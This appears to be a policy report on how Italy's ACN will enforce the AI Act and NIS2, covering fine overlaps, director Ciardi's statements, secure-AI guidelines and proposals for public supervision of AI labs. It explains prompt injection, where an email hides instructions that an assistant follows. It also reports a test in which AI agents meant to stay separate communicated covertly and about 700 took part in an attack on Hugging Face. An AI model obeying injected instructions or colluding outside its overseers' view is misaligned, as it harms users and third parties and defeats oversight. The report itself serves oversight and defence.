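- **NIS2:** 2 per cent of €2 billion, or €40 million.

The distributor risks the €60 million fine only for breaching its own duties as a deployer, such as following the instructions, monitoring the system and reporting serious incidents. If the cause was that the system accepted false readings too easily, the provider is at fault under Article 15. Suppose the provider has 80 employees and a turnover of €20 million. Its maximum fine is €600,000, because the lower limit applies to small firms. That is one hundredth of its customer's maximum, although the provider has the heaviest duties. An order to withdraw its product would threaten such a firm more than the fine.

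The penalty for failing to report under Article 73 is less clear. The AI Act's list of breaches subject to the 3 per cent limit covers the deployer's duty to report and the provider's duty to have a reporting procedure, but not the provider's duty to report. The penalty for a provider that reports late therefore depends largely on national rules.

Fining the provider for a weak product and the distributor for poor security is not double punishment, because they are different companies with different duties. Fining the distributor twice is also acceptable if it did two separate things wrong, such as keeping no backups and ignoring the provider's instructions on human oversight.

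The difficult case is a single omission that breaks both laws. If the distributor never changed the password on the maintenance account, as the instructions required, it would breach both the access control requirements of NIS2 and the AI Act's duty to follow the instructions. NIS2 rules out a second fine when a data protection authority has already fined the same conduct, but it has no such rule for the AI Act. Article 99 of the AI Act only requires the authority to take account of fines that other authorities have imposed for the same act. ACN enforces both laws in Italy, so there may be no other authority whose fines it has to consider.

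The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence, and the rule can cover administrative fines as heavy as these. In its 2022 *bpost* judgment, the EU Court of Justice allowed two sets of proceedings over the same facts only if the law makes the second penalty foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the total penalty is proportionate to the offence. Italy's general law on administrative fines, Law 689/1981, points towards a single, increased fine when one act breaks several provisions, unless another law provides otherwise. The draft decree cites that law in its preamble.

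ACN could therefore probably open both cases over the password, but it would struggle to justify the full €100 million. Having one agency handle both cases makes coordination easier, but it also gives the distributor a reason to be careful about what it tells CSIRT Italia in the first 24 hours, when ACN most needs a frank account of the attack.

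## What Ciardi has said about regulating AI, 2023 to November 2026

Ciardi wants rules for AI, but light ones. She set out this view most fully at a conference in Rome on 9 July 2026, where she rejected deregulation but also warned against red tape. Much of what she has said in public since 2023 is about cybersecurity in general, or about training. Her statements have no legal force, but the law leaves ACN a good deal of choice about which AI systems to examine first and how strictly, and the views of the people who run the agency will influence those choices.

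### Training and competitiveness

The news agency Adnkronos interviewed Ciardi about AI at an event it organised in Rome, "Digital transformation: inside AI". It probably took place in 2024 or early 2025, since she mentioned the attention AI had received at the G7, which Italy chaired in 2024.

Ciardi treated AI mainly as a matter of national standing, arguing that a country's competitiveness and its place in international politics now depend on it, and that Italy knows this. She described ACN's role modestly, as securing certain systems, and spoke mostly about training. ACN works with universities and with the ITS, Italy's post-secondary technical institutes, to make courses quicker and more effective. Ciardi said the field needs engineers and also people with a humanities education who can learn to manage these systems. She also wanted fast retraining for workers whose jobs will suit the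 new economy less well.

She did not discuss regulation in that interview. ACN had no formal role in supervising AI at the time, so the interviewer had little reason to ask her about it.

By 2026 she was speaking for an AI authority. On 3 March she spoke at a conference on cybersecurity and resilience in the European market, subtitled "challenges and rules in the age of artificial intelligence", according to the programme, Università degli Studi di Milano's *Cybersecurity e resilienza nel mercato europeo* (2026). Law professors, an investor and an officer of the Guardia di Finanza also spoke.

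### The Rome conference of July 2026

The Luiss School of Government and the Med-Or Italian Foundation, a foreign policy think tank, organized the July conference, "Geopolitics, technologies and security". Adnkronos reported Ciardi's remarks the same day, and the local news site OlbiaNotizie carried the text under the title *Cybersicurezza, Ciardi (Acn): "Fattore abilitante per esistenza stessa società digitali"*.

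More than half of the remarks are about cybersecurity in general. Ciardi said that Italy should stop treating it as a separate compartment of security, because digital societies cannot exist without it. She called the threat existential and said that ACN helps to protect health care, electricity, gas and water. She then called AI "the crucial challenge of our day" and ACN one of the national reference agencies for it. She said that a country that invests in technology and takes on challenges such as AI can compete in the world, and that Italy and Europe have to take part.

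Ciardi argued that AI is so powerful and pervasive, and can produce such extraordinary results "for good and ill", that having no rules at all is unthinkable. She said the rules should put people at the centre but must not turn into *lacci o lacciuoli*, a stock Italian phrase for red tape. She asked for "agile and intelligent" regulation that would contain the extreme risks of certain technologies without slowing digital development, which she said drives a country's growth.

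The case for having some rules is sound, but hardly anyone in the European debate proposed having none. The Digital Omnibus, dated the day before the conference, kept the high-risk rules and moved their starting dates. Parliament had received the draft decree on ACN's own powers six days before the conference. The open questions that week were how much to demand of companies, how soon, and who should check compliance. Ciardi took no position on any of them in the published remarks.

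Adnkronos introduced this part of the speech as an attack on Italian and European bureaucracy. But in the words it quoted, Ciardi criticised red tape in general and did not name a law, an institution or a procedure, so the quotes are weak grounds for calling her a critic of the AI Act.

### Which risks and which burdens?

Ciardi gave no example of an extreme risk, and the AI Act has no category with that name. She could have meant at least two quite different things.

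One reading is that Ciardi meant the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with a biological weapon or the loss of human control over a system. The Act calls the large-scale dangers of these models *systemic risks* and imposes extra duties on their developers. The Commission supervises those duties, so on this reading Ciardi was describing the Commission's job rather than her agency's.

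She could also have meant an AI failure that cuts off a city's power or disrupts its hospitals. Such a failure is much closer to ACN's work, and she had just listed electricity and health care among the things to protect.

Neither reading covers the job applicant whom a biased program rejects, or the student whose exam it marks wrongly. These harms are serious for the people involved but not extreme in any ordinary sense, though the AI Act classifies the systems as high-risk. Such cases will probably make up a large part of ACN's caseload after December 2027, but ACN would examine few of them if it prioritised containing extreme risks. Ciardi's other principle, putting people at the centre, supports examining them, and she did not explain how to choose when the two principles conflict.

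Ciardi did not specify the burdens either. A company might complain about the technical documentation for a high-risk system, about having to report one attack under two laws, or about rules whose starting date keeps changing. These complaints need different remedies. ACN could make double reporting easier by designing a single form for both reports. Only the EU can cut the documentation that the AI Act requires, and less documentation would leave ACN with less to examine when somebody complains about a system. "Agile" might also refer to the regulatory sandboxes that ACN and AgID must set up together, but Ciardi did not mention them.

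Her phrase about people at the centre is easy to confuse with *human oversight*, a specific duty under the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, overrule its output and stop it. A company could agree with everything in Ciardi's speech and still sell a system that nobody can switch off. In the speech, Ciardi does not address Article 14 or say which decisions a person should always make.

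She also did not mention Law 132/2025, NIS2 or security by design. The speech came closest to the law's content when she called ACN "one of" the reference agencies, which is accurate because the law gives AgID the other leading role. She presented AI as one of ACN's fields of expertise, alongside infrastructure and training, and left out the inspections and fines.

### From late July to November

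Ciardi's next statements were about cybersecurity, not AI. Later in July she gave Il Sole 24 Ore figures that included a 310 per cent rise in incident notifications, according to Zazoom's digest *Ciardi Acn* (2026). She said there that ACN now hears of more incidents because of NIS2. A week later L'Opinionista's *Crescono gli attacchi informatici ma mancano i “difensori”* (2026) quoted her on how often attackers hit Italian public offices, hospitals, companies and critical infrastructure. The article is about the shortage of people to defend them, and it reports ACN's view that the country needs both technical and humanities graduates. This matches what Ciardi told Adnkronos, so she and the agency seem to agree, at least on training.

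On 5 November she took part in the launch of a book on criminal law and cybersecurity, alongside the chief executive of the defence company Leonardo and the national anti-mafia prosecutor. Radio Radicale's recording of the event is *Presentazione del volume "Diritto penale e cybersecurity"* (2026). Milano Finanza published an interview with her on 13 November, and la Repubblica published one on 16 November about investment and the manipulation of elections.

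An ACN official who warns about manipulated votes is describing a danger that the agency can only partly address, because it shares responsibility with other authorities. The AI Act treats systems designed to influence how people vote as high-risk, and the 2026 decree puts them under the Garante. Agcom coordinates the rules for the online platforms where manipulation spreads. ACN deals with hacking and can act against a company that fails to mark synthetic video as such.

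### ACN's guidance on building secure AI

ACN itself has taken a much more detailed position on security by design. In November 2023, it and cybersecurity agencies from 17 other countries endorsed guidelines for developing secure AI systems, led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA. The Italian edition is NCSC and CISA's *Linee guida per lo sviluppo di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale sicuri* (2024). Contributors included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The NCSC presented the guidelines as a response to a warning by its then chief executive, Lindy Cameron, about the dangers of adding security to AI systems years after their release.

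The guidelines follow a system through four stages. Suppose a regional health service wants an assistant that reads patients' emails and books their appointments.

At the design stage, the developers first ask whether the task needs AI at all. If it does, they work out who might attack the system and how a successful attack would affect patients, staff and the service. One obvious threat is *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides an instruction in an email and the assistant follows it as though it came from the hospital. The guidelines recommend limits on what a system can do, so the assistant might be able to book a visit but not delete a record. If the health service uses another company's model, it should check that company's security and control what patient data leaves its own network. Developers should treat an imported model like untrusted code by scanning it and running it in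 isolation.

During development, the team checks the security of its suppliers and documents what it builds. It keeps track of its data, models and software so it knows what to protect and what to restore after an attack. It also manages *technical debt*, the shortcuts that save time but make the system harder to secure later.

At the deployment stage, before patients use the assistant, the health service protects the computers and the model against theft and tampering and prepares an incident plan. Someone should already know who can take the assistant offline if it starts sending people other patients' details.

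During operation and maintenance, the health service logs and monitors how the assistant behaves, manages updates carefully, and shares what it learns with others. Security work must continue after launch because an update can change the behaviour of a system that passed every test before its release.

At all four stages, the guidelines make suppliers, including those that provide only a component, responsible for the security of an AI system, because users can rarely see enough of the system to judge its security themselves. The safest setting should be the default. Where a supplier cannot remove a risk, it should tell customers what risk they are accepting and how to use the product safely.

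The guidelines are voluntary. One article of Law 132/2025 comes close to making their main idea binding, since it makes cybersecurity throughout an AI system's life an "essential precondition" for respecting rights. But the article also rules out new obligations beyond those in the AI Act. A company that ignored the 2023 advice would therefore face a fine only if it also broke a binding rule, such as the AI Act's security requirements for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027.

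ACN has also contributed to AI guidance for public offices, although AgID leads that work. ACN was in the working group for AgID's *Bozza di linee guida per l’adozione di IA nella pubblica amministrazione* (2025), a draft on how public bodies should adopt AI. A second draft, AgID's *Bozza di Linee Guida per lo sviluppo di sistemi di Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), covers how they should develop it. ACN made its most recent appeal in early December 2026. According to Zazoom's *Dagli Usa a Roma allarme IA Potenziare le difese digitali* (2026), it repeated a call from the US National Security Agency to renew digital defences faster because of the threat to the encryption that protects bank accounts, medical records and state secrets.

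ACN describes its own AI role in its annual report to Parliament, the *Relazione sull'attività svolta dall'Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale* (2026), which the then director, Frattasi, introduced. Parts of it resemble Ciardi's July speech. Both call cybersecurity an "enabling factor" and argue for controlling the risks of AI without losing competitiveness. The report adds that using AI too little is also a risk.

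But it describes ACN's supervisory powers as covering AI systems that threaten public security, digital infrastructure or the strategic interests of the state. Article 20 of the law is broader and also makes ACN responsible for recruitment software that threatens none of these. The report recognises elsewhere that AI can harm fundamental rights, so the wording may only reflect the habits of a cybersecurity agency. Those habits still matter because ACN has few staff and must choose which complaints to open first.

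### Colao and Baldoni on what the state needs

Two people who helped to build ACN made more specific proposals in the autumn of 2026. Vittorio Colao, the former innovation minister, wants more engineers and fewer lawyers in the field. Pace reports his complaint that Italy specialises in "certifications of every kind" and neglects substance. He wants the country to worry less about certified email and more about infrastructure. Large companies, especially in finance, have improved their defences, while smaller ones lag behind. Public bodies' defences are even more uneven because nobody has designed an overall architecture for their systems. He argues that AI makes the need for money and staff more urgent, because attacks are larger and deeper and leave less time to react.

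Ciardi was talking about the wider labour market when she said the field needs more than engineers, so she was not contradicting Colao, whose remark was about defending networks. A hospital under a ransomware attack, for example, needs engineers. Her view suits ACN's new job better than his does, although she did not make this argument herself. To decide whether a recruitment program discriminates, an authority needs statisticians who can test it and lawyers who know what counts as discrimination, and it could easily have too few of both.

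ACN's hiring has so far been closer to Colao's advice. Its *90 assunzioni di esperti con orientamento tecnico scientifico* (2025) advertised 90 permanent posts for technical and scientific experts, including twelve for specialists in AI systems, ten for cybersecurity inspectors and three for cryptographers. Twelve AI experts would be a useful start, but they would have to cover the agency's own use of AI as well as everyone else's products.

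Roberto Baldoni, ACN's first director and now an adviser at the Italian embassy in Washington, is more worried about what governments do not know. *Supervisione pubblica dentro i laboratori* (Michelin, 2026) describes his proposal to place independent supervisors inside the laboratories that develop the most advanced AI. Baldoni builds on Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. He would extend this into a public system that officially accredits supervisors, protects them from retaliation and sets rules on conflicts of interest. The companies would remain legally responsible for their models but would no longer decide alone how much catastrophic risk society should accept, which Baldoni regards as a political decision.

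The article uses a security test at OpenAI to illustrate the problem. AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. According to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The 2023 guidelines recommend limits on what a system can do, but they mostly cover attacks on AI by outsiders. In this case the agents were the attackers, which their developers had not foreseen. Baldoni argues that a model's behaviour depends on its tools, memory, permissions and contact with other agents, so an inspector who examines only the model can miss the danger.

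His proposal gives "extreme risks" a concrete meaning and suggests a way to contain them, while Ciardi's speech does neither. Italy would struggle to carry it out alone, because the leading laboratories are in the United States and China, and within the EU the Commission supervises their models. ACN's powers also apply mostly once a system is on the market or in use.

Baldoni's other advice is easier for Italy to follow. In an interview with Rossi (2026), in *L’IA sta cambiando il paradigma della sicurezza*, he urged democratic institutions to build their own technical expertise and not depend on outside consultants or the AI laboratories. An authority that needs a company's help to understand its product is poorly placed to fine it. Ciardi, Colao and Baldoni all want Italy to invest more in technology or in the people who understand it, though in these statements none of them says how much.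 Colao and Baldoni also have reason to defend an agency they helped to create.
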